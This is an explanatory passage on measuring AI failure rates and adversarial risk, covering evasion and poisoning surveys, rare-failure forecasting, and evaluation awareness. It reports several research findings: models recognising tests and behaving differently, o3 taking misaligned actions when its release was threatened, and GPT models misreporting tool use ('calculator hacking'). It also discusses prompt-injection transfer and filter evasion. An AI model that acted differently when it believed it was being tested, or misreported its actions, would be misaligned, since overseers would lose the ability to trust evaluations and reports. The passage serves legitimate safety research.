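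The survey probably missed some attacks, because people can report only what they notice, and a successful evasion looks like any other file that the detector let through. Respondents who thought evasion was irrelevant to their work mostly said that outsiders could not reach the inputs, that their use of the model made evasion unlikely, or that nobody would have a motive. Respondents at security companies rated evasion as more relevant than other respondents did.

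*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 practitioners about who could access their data and models. Outsiders had the access needed for a white-box evasion attack in 4.1% of cases and for a black-box evasion attack in 34.6%. The table compares how many queries outsiders may send with how many published black-box attacks need. About 19% of the practitioners did not answer this question.

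| Number of queries | Practitioners who allow it | Published attacks that need it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | – |
| No limit | 15.6% | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that research often assumes that attackers have more access than they do in practice, since most attacks need a number of queries that few companies allow. This overstates the mismatch, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows a million. The eight attacks in the third row could therefore work on at least the 24% of systems in the last three rows. The 4.1% figure for white-box attacks may also understate the risk, because almost half of the respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned models from third parties. Where the original model is public, an attacker can use it to prepare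 an attack, as Britain's NCSC warns.

The criticism is fairer for poisoning. In most of the poisoning studies the survey considered, the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data, but 71.6% of respondents said that outsiders could not reach their training data at all. Many of these companies still used some data from public sources, and later work on language models showed that a few hundred documents can be enough to poison a model.

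### From an image file to a photograph

Many attacks on image classifiers assume that the attacker can give the model an exact image file. An attacker who wants a car to misread a road sign has to change the sign itself, and the car's camera then produces the file. From a distance, the sign covers fewer pixels, so each pixel averages several of the attacker's changes. A different angle stretches the attacker's pattern and moves it across the camera's pixel grid. Lighting changes the colours, and the camera adds noise.

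A toy classifier shows why tiny changes to an image must line up with the classifier's weights to have a large effect. Its score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, with each weight set at random to +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who changes every pixel value by 2, always in the direction that raises the score, raises it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 2 = 200. If the pattern of changes shifts by one pixel relative to the weights, about half of the changes lower the score instead, and the total effect is typically around √10,000 × 0.01 × 2 = 2. Real image classifiers tolerate small shifts better than this toy one, so an attack on them may lose less of its effect.

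In slides for a talk, Hammel reports that a classifier labelled an altered picture of a stop sign as a 50 speed limit with 99.9% confidence when it received the original file. When it received a smartphone photograph of the same altered picture, it labelled it "stop" with 97.6% confidence. The alteration also failed when Hammel applied it to a picture of the sign in a different pose, which the classifier labelled "stop" with 98.0% confidence. This is a demonstration on one image, so it cannot show how often such attacks fail.

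It also does not show that road signs are safe. Someone who alters a real sign can make visible changes, and Hammel notes that larger stickers resist noise better. A(x) for a physical attack therefore excludes most faint pixel patterns but includes large, visible marks that are missing from a test limited to tiny changes. A classifier could do badly on the digital test and well on the road, or the other way round.

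### When an incomplete defence still helps

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a defence should make attacks more expensive, because real attackers choose the cheapest method and give up when an attack costs more than it earns. Companies therefore rarely need to stop every attacker. The researchers reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning from four leading security conferences and found that only three gave a cost in money and none counted the attackers' working time. In a 2021 competition to evade phishing detectors, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Counting only queries would miss the time the winners may have spent thinking.

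If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a success costs c/p on average. At $1 per attempt and the success rates in the 2026 competition, a success would cost about $200 against the most robust model and $12 against the least robust. An attacker who expects to earn $50 from each victim would lose money attacking the most robust model and profit from attacking the least robust. Someone who hopes to steal $100,000 would find either model worth attacking.

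Rate limits work in the same way. If an attacker gets ten independent attempts before the operator blocks the account, at least one would succeed in about 5% of cases when each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, and in about 59% when each has an 8.5% chance. A limit therefore helps most when the model is already fairly robust. It helps less if the attacker can open new accounts or practise on a private copy. For prompt injection, attackers can often rent the same commercial model and test their text on it before sending it to a victim.

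Layers can add much more protection if they fail on different inputs. Three filters that each miss 10% of attacks let through only 0.1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they all miss the same attacks. Facebook's spam filter, one of the case studies by Apruzzese and colleagues, combines machine learning with other methods in every layer. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Spammers do not see the final verdict at once, which makes it harder for them to learn which change worked.

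Layers built from similar models offer less protection. Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of filters as well as single ones, though they still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. Attacks also get through complete commercial systems. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) examines messages collected over ten months that passed every security layer at five companies and were then reported by recipients. The collection leaves out the messages that the layers blocked and those that fooled recipients, so it cannot show how much the layers helped.

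The cost argument is weakest where one attack works on many victims. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several families of models. If an attacker spends $200 to find a text that works on 100 similar agents, the cost per victim is $2. Developers who rely on cost to deter attackers therefore need to measure both how many attempts it takes to find a successful attack and how well that attack transfers to other users.

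## How much does a test without failures prove?

Developers sometimes test a model on everything they have collected and see no failures. For example, an agent may complete 3,000 test tasks without deleting a file it should have kept. Its failure rate may be zero, or it may just be low enough that no failure occurred in 3,000 trials.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the model fails in one trial. If the trials are independent, all n of them succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. A 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

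(1 − p)^n = 0.05,
n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3,
p ≈ 3/n.

The last step uses ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is accurate for small p. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 3,000 clean trials the bound is 0.1%. If the agent's true failure rate were higher than that, at least 95% of such tests would contain at least one failure. The one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser bound of about 2.2%, because it has to hold for any number of failures.

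If the developers see one failure in 3,000 tasks, fix it and repeat the same tasks without a failure, the bound does not apply to the second run because they have reused the test set. The first run, with its one failure, gives a valid bound of about 4.7/n, or 0.16%.

To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below a small value p, testers need about 3/p trials without a failure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. They say the company would have to test its car for at least 100 million miles. For 95% confidence, it would need about 300 million miles without a crash, because a car that crashes once per 100 million miles on average still has a 37% chance of driving 100 million miles safely.

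### Many uses and long tasks

The expected number of failures is the number of uses multiplied by p. A failure with a one-in-a-million probability, like the accidental trigger in the backdoor example, has a 99% chance of not appearing in 10,000 test queries, but developers should expect it 100 times in 100 million uses. A test without failures would not rule out a much worse model either, because a bound of 3/10,000 on p allows up to 30,000 expected failures in 100 million uses.

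*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies the same multiplication to language models. Models with similar benchmark scores could differ by an order of magnitude in expected failures, although the ratios depended on what counted as a failure, such as gibberish. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and Tiwari, 2026) also found that models with indistinguishable benchmark accuracy can have substantially different failure rates. An ordinary benchmark has too few questions to distinguish such models. On 1,000 questions, a model that is right 99.99% of the time has a 90% chance of a perfect score, and one that is right 99.999% of the time has a 99% chance.

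Long tasks multiply the risk within a single use. If an agent makes an error at each step with probability 0.1%, independently of the other steps, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 steps is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 63%.

A test of 3,000 separate steps without a failure gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the error rate per step. If errors are independent, an agent with that rate goes wrong in most tasks of 1,000 steps, so the test cannot rule out such an agent. If errors are not independent, the same rate could mean that anywhere from 0.1% of tasks (all the errors in 1,000 tasks fall in one of them) to 100% (every task contains exactly one error) are affected.

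An error matters less if the system can detect and correct it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed a million-step puzzle. A system has a 95% chance of doing this only if it leaves an error uncorrected in at most about one step in 20 million. By the rule of three, establishing such a rate would require about 60 million steps without an uncorrected error. The researchers instead measured the much higher error rate of the underlying language models on a random sample of steps, and used a formula to estimate how the whole system would perform. The formula is useful only if later steps are no harder than the sampled ones. In this puzzle, the error rate stayed stable as disks were added.

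### Related or unrepresentative trials

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a test can repeat the same prompt many times and get different answers. The stress-testing study collected 9,000 answers per model to 90 prompts. If a test of that size found no failures, the rule of three would bound the average failure rate on those 90 prompts at 0.03%. But if the model always fails on some prompts and never on others, the 9,000 answers contain only 90 independent trials, and the bound for new prompts is 3.3%.

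A clean result also depends on the person or program that checks the answers. If the grader detects only half of the failures, the rule of three applies to the failures it would detect, and the bound on the rate of all failures doubles to 6/n.

More trials do not help with kinds of input that the test leaves out. Suppose 1% of uses involve a language that none of the 3,000 test tasks used. The model might fail on all of these, so the bound on the overall failure rate is

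0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 1.1%.

Even a million tasks from P without a failure would leave it at about 1%. The bound is also of little use for predicting failures when attackers steer towards them, or when a model behaves differently because it is being tested.

### Forecasting from near misses

A test that records only success or failure discards some information. A model may refuse a dangerous request in a test but have a 1% chance of answering it on another attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such near misses to forecast failures in a deployment much larger than the test. Their method has five steps:

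1. For each test query x, estimate the elicitation probability p(x), the chance that one answer to x shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p(x)), which rises as p(x) rises.
3. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Using only the ten highest scores in the test, fit the straight line ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.
4. For a deployment of n queries, find the score that one query in n exceeds. Setting S = 1/n gives ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a.
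5. Convert this score back to a probability, pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

Suppose the line passes through a score of −2.0 for one query in 100 and −1.5 for one in 1,000. These scores correspond to elicitation probabilities of 0.06% and 1.1%, so a test that samples one answer to each of 1,000 queries would probably show no failure. Each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.5 to the score, so for one query in 100,000 the score is −0.5 and the probability is 19%. The developers should therefore expect the worst query in a deployment of 100,000 queries to produce the behaviour about one time in five.

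The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the highest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of a large sample's maximum approaches one of three types. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which ln S is nearly straight at high scores. They support this assumption by analogy with how language models improve during training, so it still needs to be tested in experiments.

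For their main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. The researchers fitted the line to 100 to 1,000 queries and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They also forecast how often queries exceed a given elicitation probability, and the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one failure when every query gets one answer:

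1 − (1 − p(x₁)) · (1 − p(x₂)) · … · (1 − p(xₙ)).

The aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is likely to succeed. These forecasts were tested for up to 500,000 queries, drawn repeatedly from the same 100,000. The table compares their average errors with those of a simpler method, which fits a normal curve to all the scores. The errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

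| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasts of the highest probability were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time, and 86% when the researchers forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so if 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, which is a factor of about 3,000. Many of these errors may be harmless, because the researchers mostly measured the probability of one exact sentence, and it hardly matters whether that is one in a billion or one in a trillion. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal curve.

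In a smaller experiment that came closer to what developers want to know, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 whole answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each answer contained a key piece of dangerous information. The forecasts had an average error of 0.17 on a base-10 log scale, a factor of about 1.5. When no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but one in the simulated deployment did, the forecast also exceeded 50% three times out of four.

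None of this tests a forecast at the scale of a commercial service, which may process billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated deployments were small enough to be used as test sets. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source.

### A test on real prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real users' chatbot prompts that the WildChat dataset marks as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, with 250 test prompts and 2,050 others, it was too low by a factor of about 60, though they chose this example to illustrate a large error.

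They trace the error to three sources. The first is chance variation in the highest test scores, but this usually makes the forecast too high, so it probably doesn't explain eleven underestimates. The second is curvature, because a straight line becomes inaccurate if the true relationship is curved. The third is a rare kind of input that the test misses. In one of their artificial tasks, optimised attack prompts made up 0.32% of the data. A test with 44 prompts had about an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment with 891 usually contained at least one. A more flexible curve may correct for curvature, but a curve fitted to ordinary prompts contains no information about the missing kind.

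The missing kind of input may also explain why Jones and colleagues got better results. Their queries for each question came from one language model following one set of instructions and were probably more alike than prompts from thousands of people. The evidence against the method is also limited to one dataset and one easily measured behaviour.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecast is accurate. On the toxic prompts, a version of this training designed to change the model very little reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may get a better score without becoming safer, and suggest checking the model with measurements that the training did not use.

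### Searching for failures

Developers can search for failures instead of waiting for them to appear. Uesato and colleagues tested programs that controlled a simulated car and humanoid. The humanoid fell about once in 110,000 attempts, so a random test of just under 300,000 attempts, as many as in its entire training, would have had at least a 6% chance of producing no falls.

The finished program failed too rarely for the researchers to learn from its failures, so they used earlier, weaker versions that failed more often. They used these versions to train a second network to predict which starting conditions are dangerous, then tested the finished program on the conditions the network rated most dangerous. The table gives the number of attempts needed, and the figures for finding a failure are medians.

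| Task | Random testing | Guided testing |
|---|---|---|
| Find one crash of the car | 1,000 | 5 |
| Find one fall of the humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the car's crash rate | 11,000 | 750 |
| Estimate the humanoid's fall rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |

Estimates counted as good enough if 95% of them were within a factor of three of the true failure rate. Guided testing cut the testing needed to find a failure by a factor of hundreds or thousands, but cut the testing needed to estimate the failure rate by factors of only 14 and 34.

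One example is enough to prove that a failure exists, but its rate depends on how often the conditions that cause it occur in use. Suppose sharp bends make up 1% of roads in use but half of a test with 1,000 drives, and the car crashes on 50 of the 500 bends and on none of the other roads. The crash rate in the test is 5%. Reweighting the test to match the roads in use, as under covariate shift, counts each crash on a bend as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a crash, which lowers the estimated rate to 0.1%. Statisticians call this importance sampling when the test is skewed on purpose. But 500 drives without a crash on the other roads leave an upper bound of 0.6% on the crash rate there, six times the overall estimate. A reliable estimate therefore has to cover those roads too, although a search for failures can ignore them.

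Many searches provide no weights. If a program invents a string of 20 tokens that makes a model misbehave, and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, someone typing tokens at random would produce that string once in about 10⁹⁴ attempts. An attacker can use the string, but we learn almost nothing from it about how often the model fails for ordinary users. A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret, because there may be failures where it didn't look. Uesato's method, for instance, would miss a failure unlike any in the weaker versions.

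Researchers have adapted these ideas to language models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes a model less safe by altering its internal activations, samples harmful answers from this version, and weights them to estimate how often the original would give them. For a given query, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. With ordinary sampling, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing such a failure in 500 answers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses multilevel splitting, which approaches a rare event in stages. If there are six stages, and each has a 10% chance of being reached from the one before, the final event has a probability of one in a million. The paper's estimates could replace the repeated sampling in the first step of the extreme-value forecast.

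Developers can check such estimates only where direct counting is practical. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates failure rates for a stated distribution of prompts. Where the researchers also sampled directly, the results agreed closely, but they make no claim about accuracy for much rarer failures. Direct counts are also uncertain. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports 8 failures in 100,000 runs of one model, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3.5 to 16 in 100,000.

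Automated auditing can also start from ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at OpenAI that samples recent conversations, has an unreleased model write the next answer to each, and searches the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour. Because the conversations are a sample of real use, the share of bad answers also estimates the failure rate. Applied to GPT-5.1 after the fact, the audit found "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator but acted as if it had searched for the answer. This behaviour was fairly common, so finding it is little evidence of how well the audit finds rare ones.

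Even with a representative sample, the estimated rate can be far off. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 answers, but later measured 35.2 in real use. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. Rare failures can also be missed by chance. One that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and weighting the results to correct for this, as Uesato's team did, but this would not reveal failures that depend on a new tool absent from the old conversations.

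## Do language models behave differently when they are tested?

A failure rate measured in a test predicts failures in use only if the model responds to a test prompt as it would to the same prompt from a user. Many tests don't resemble real use, and language models can often detect the difference. Researchers use "evaluation awareness" both for a model's ability to tell that it is being tested and for its stated belief that it is. Different evidence is needed to show that a model can tell tests from real use, that it says in its reasoning that it is being tested, and that it acts differently as a result.

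Let s be the share of test prompts that a model takes for tests, and v the share of real prompts that it wrongly takes for tests. Suppose it misbehaves at rate a when it takes a prompt for real use, and at rate b when it takes it for a test. The rate of misbehaviour in use minus the rate in the test is

[v·b + (1 − v)·a] − [s·b + (1 − s)·a] = (s − v)(a − b).

With s = 90%, v = 8%, a = 10% and b = 1%, the model would misbehave in 1.9% of test cases and 9.3% of real ones. The two rates are equal if the model cannot tell tests from real use (s = v) or behaves the same way in both (a = b). The formula does not include what the model says about tests, so those statements matter only as evidence about s, v, a and b. The formula also assumes that test prompts and real prompts are otherwise equally likely to cause misbehaviour, but developers often choose test prompts because they are difficult.

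### Recognising a test

Researchers measure whether models can recognise tests by showing them transcripts of known origin and asking which ones come from tests. Needham and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, split equally between chat tests, real chats, agent tests and real agent tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, the team asked nine models about each transcript in five wordings, and two people did the same task for comparison.

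The measure was the AUROC, here the chance that a random test scores higher than a random real conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model, with 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent transcripts. On chats, the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77. The two people did better than every model, with 0.81 on chats and 0.996 on agent transcripts, but two people are a small sample.

All the models answered "test" too often. The AUROC does not reflect this, because it depends only on how a model ranks the transcripts. In *ShutdownMod* (2026), which turns records of agents' work into tests, two models rated transcripts from 0 to 1 for how much they resembled tests. Tests averaged 0.966 and real transcripts 0.807. A cut-off of 0.95 still caught 90.0% of the tests and wrongly flagged only 8.2% of the real transcripts. *ShutdownMod* chose the cut-off on these same transcripts, so it would probably do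 slightly worse on new ones.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project of LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested twelve models on 746 transcripts. Their AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, well below its result in the earlier study, so scores from different sets of transcripts are not comparable.

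Li and colleagues also found two sources of bias. Questions chosen because they worked well on one model could understate another model's AUROC by up to 0.08. Every judge also rated real transcripts as more like real use when Claude models had written the answers than when GPT or Gemini models had, and which model wrote the answers explained 11.25% of the variation in scores.

Some models recognise a test's format but not its purpose. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open models, of which 24 did better than chance at telling tests from real use in chat transcripts. It then used 5,733 prompts that combined two formats (benchmark and casual) with two purposes (test and real use), so that the format no longer revealed the purpose. The best AUROC fell from 0.714 to 0.622, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's fell from 0.644 to 0.491, which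 is no better than guessing. This model took prompts in benchmark format for tests even when they came from real use. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, so larger ones may depend less on format.

### Mentioning a test

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers have a second model read this reasoning and flag any statement that the first model is being tested. Nobody asks the first model about tests, so these statements are spontaneous.

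In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported such statements in o3, a reasoning model. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the statements became more common during a stage of reinforcement learning that was meant to improve o3's abilities and came before any safety training. The share of runs with such statements rose from 2% to 20.6% in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend, but stayed at zero in tests of ability. The training included no alignment tests, so the model had not simply learned to recognise tests it had trained on.

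The model's reasoning is hard to interpret. Some passages switched between "the evaluation" and "the training environment", and others used words such as "scoreboard" and "watchers" for whatever the model thought was grading it. OpenAI therefore prefers a broader category, metagaming, which covers any reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the scenario. With this category, OpenAI does not have to decide whether the model thought it was in a test, in training or in use.

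A model may recognize a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's results for two Claude models. When AISI asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified test settings 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being in a test only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Developers who tracked only spontaneous statements would have concluded that awareness had fallen by about four fifths. Asking directly may overestimate awareness during the task, because the question itself may have given the model the idea that it was being tested.

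Researchers have therefore looked for a signal inside the model using linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers and compare it with a threshold. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that such probes could separate test prompts from real ones in Llama-3.3-70B. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found the same in six other open models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each. However, a prompt's probe score hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models a probe with random weights predicted this better.

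Donnelly and colleagues tried to check such probes against a known answer. They trained a model to add a symbol to its response whenever it took a prompt for a test, then tried to predict the symbol from the model's internal numbers. None of the three kinds of method they tried could predict it reliably. But the symbol is an imperfect label. When the researchers told the model that it belonged to the family that uses the symbol, the model added it to 99.7% of responses to a multiple-choice exam but only 5.0% of responses to a standard set of harmful requests, less than the 14.8% for real chats. The results are therefore better evidence about detecting when a model recognizes exam questions than about detecting when it recognizes safety tests.

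### Acting on it

Researchers cannot show that awareness of a test changed a model's behavior by comparing runs in which it mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. Suppose they run 1,000 blatant scenarios and 1,000 subtle ones. The model mentions a test in 800 of the blatant runs and 200 of the subtle ones. It misbehaves in 2% of the blatant runs and 20% of the subtle ones, whether or not it mentions a test. Overall, it misbehaves in 5.6% of the runs in which it mentions a test and 16.4% of the others, even though awareness has no effect.

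Researchers can avoid this problem by changing a model's awareness of being tested while keeping the scenario the same. For example, they can add or remove sentences about tests in the model's reasoning and let it continue from there. Donnelly and colleagues report that doing this changed how often models acted covertly in the September 2025 study, whereas a 2026 study found at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models.

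Another way is to change the model's internal numbers. In the method Heidari and colleagues used, researchers write pairs of prompts, one of which tells the model that it is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference between the internal numbers h for the two kinds of prompt gives a direction,

d = average of (h_real − h_test),

and during later answers they steer the model with

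h ← h + α·d.

A positive α makes the model's internal state more like its state in real use, and a negative α makes it more like its state in a test. If the model misbehaves more in a test when α is positive, the ordinary test probably understated its misconduct. Researchers also need to try changes of the same size in random directions, because any large change can disturb a model. At some strengths, Qwen3-32B returned empty answers.

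Heidari and colleagues steered four models towards the test side, which raised a score for how clearly the models mentioned tests by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, but they did not measure misconduct. Nayan and colleagues measured conduct and found that steering changed results on three tasks when random directions did not, though they worked mainly with models of 1 and 4 billion parameters. An experiment from 2025 is a clearer check because its researchers had trained a model to write a certain kind of code annotation only in tests. Steering towards real use reduced the annotations. This shows that the method can work when a behaviour depends on awareness, although the researchers had created that dependence through training.

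Anthropic runs similar experiments on its own models before release. According to Li and colleagues, the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 (the reports published with each model) show that steering or removing awareness-related directions changes safety-relevant behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) reports hints of evaluation awareness and a tendency to reason about how graders will score the answers. It concludes that these had "only modest behavioral effects" but calls them trends worth watching.

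Heidari and colleagues cite a case from a 2026 Anthropic system card in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment, because the model mentioned tests often enough to make the results unreliable. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the International AI Safety Report 2026, led by Yoshua Bengio, concluded that some models can tell tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. This finding leaves open how much behaviour changes for a given model and test.

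The effect can also distort tests of ability. A model that recognises a public benchmark may look for its answers instead of solving the problems. Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's best single-agent score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 83.97% to 83.73% after finding three more unintended solutions among the model's answers.

### Strategy, habit or an artificial scenario?

There are at least three possible explanations if a model misbehaves less when it recognises a test. The model may be acting strategically, behaving well because it expects a grader to reward this, and would act differently if it expected nobody to check. It may have learned to be cautious on prompts that resemble tests because caution earned rewards on similar prompts in training. Or it may have correctly recognised that the scenario is artificial and that nobody can be harmed, which could also make it behave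 worse in a test than in use.

Changing one feature of a test at a time would help to separate these explanations. If the model is strategic, its behaviour should change when only what it stands to gain is changed, which should have no effect on a model that responds to the look of a prompt. If the behaviour is a learned association, changing only the format should have the largest effect. If the model treats the scenario as fiction, the largest effect should come from making the consequences real or convincing the model that they are. A strategic model may also use the format to infer whether anybody is checking, so changing the format alone cannot rule out strategy.

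OpenAI ran two versions of a question-answering test that told o3 it was in an evaluation. In one version, scoring above a threshold would block the model's release, and in the other, scoring below it would. As training progressed, reasoning about the evaluation increased only in the first version. If this reasoning were a habit triggered by test-like prompts, it should have increased in both, because the prompts were nearly identical. However, the second version gives the model no conflict to think about, since good answers both help the user and allow the model's release.

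The evidence about conduct in the first version is stronger. The share of runs with misaligned actions rose from 1.7% at the end of the ability training to 10.8% in the released o3, and OpenAI thinks the threat to the model's release or abilities at least partly motivated these actions. This supports the strategic explanation for that test. The model misbehaved even though it had been told about the evaluation in the prompt, so awareness does not always improve behaviour.

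The results of the framing experiments by Nayan and colleagues are harder to explain with strategy alone. The researchers gave 35 models the same harmful requests with different introductions and measured how often the models complied. The average compliance rate was 18.0% with no introduction, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. A model that behaved well only for graders should have complied more often when it believed the situation was real. The models may have taken both introductions as signs that the request was serious.

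Describing a situation as hypothetical had the opposite effect on some models and raised compliance by up to 30 percentage points. In a separate experiment with one small reasoning model and 2,587 pairs of prompts, the same change lowered clear refusals from 16.5% to 10.7%. Compliance hardly changed (11.2% and 11.4%), and most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers. These results are consistent with models treating fiction as less dangerous, which can be reasonable if the answer would be harmless.

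No single explanation accounts for all of these results, and different ones may be right for different tests. Developers can tell that a test is unrepresentative without knowing which explanation is right, but the explanation affects what they should do about it. If a model has learned an association, developers can avoid training it on prompts that resemble their tests. If it treats scenarios as fiction, they can make the scenarios more realistic. If it behaves strategically, a realistic test lowers s − v and so brings the measured rate closer to the rate in use. But the test leaves a − b unchanged, so it would reveal the misconduct without reducing it.

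### Building tests from real conversations

The most direct way to make a test realistic is to build it from real use, as OpenAI did when it had unreleased models continue real conversations. To measure how realistic these simulated conversations were, Williams and colleagues compared them with real GPT-5.2 conversations and ordinary tests. They asked GPT-5.2 to classify each transcript as a test or real use, and searched its reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for any reasoning about oversight.

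| Measure | Real use | Simulated use | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| Reasons about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The gap between ordinary tests and real use is very large, but simulation removes most of it. When GPT-5.2 classified a transcript as a test, it often relied on obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

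A model may be able to tell simulated conversations from real ones even if the rates are similar, because a simulated conversation might contain a clue that doesn't affect how much it looks like an ordinary test. GPT-5.2 also continued its own earlier conversations in this comparison, whereas before a release the new model has to continue conversations with an older one. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the last messages in real transcripts and found that the model that wrote the original messages still affected how test-like the transcripts seemed. They compared models from different companies, so the effect may be smaller between two versions of GPT-5.

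Williams and colleagues used the simulation to forecast how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur in GPT-5.4, and fixed the forecasts before seeing the results from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts across several releases were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. The frequency of disallowed content changed by at least half in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while a standard set of difficult prompts predicted it in seven.

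For GPT-5.4, the simulation did about as well as a simpler forecast, which assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as in the previous model. The simulation was more accurate for only 11 of the 20 kinds. Many rates had hardly changed between the two models, which favours the simpler forecast. For the kinds that changed most, where developers most need a forecast, the simulation was more accurate in 8 of 11 cases.

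Most of the other large errors, like the one for calculator hacking, came from an unrealistic environment, such as one where tools worked differently. This is a serious problem for testing agents, because chat tests can miss misconduct that depends on tools. An unreleased model cannot safely repeat an old task on live systems, because it could delete files or leak data. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to imitate the tools' responses, and tested this method on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

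The researchers measured realism more directly by giving a model one real and one simulated continuation and asking it to pick the real one. When the imitator had no extra information, the model chose the simulation only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitator could consult the original session, the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. Access to the original session helps less when the new model approaches the task differently, and its behaviour may be hardest to predict in those cases.

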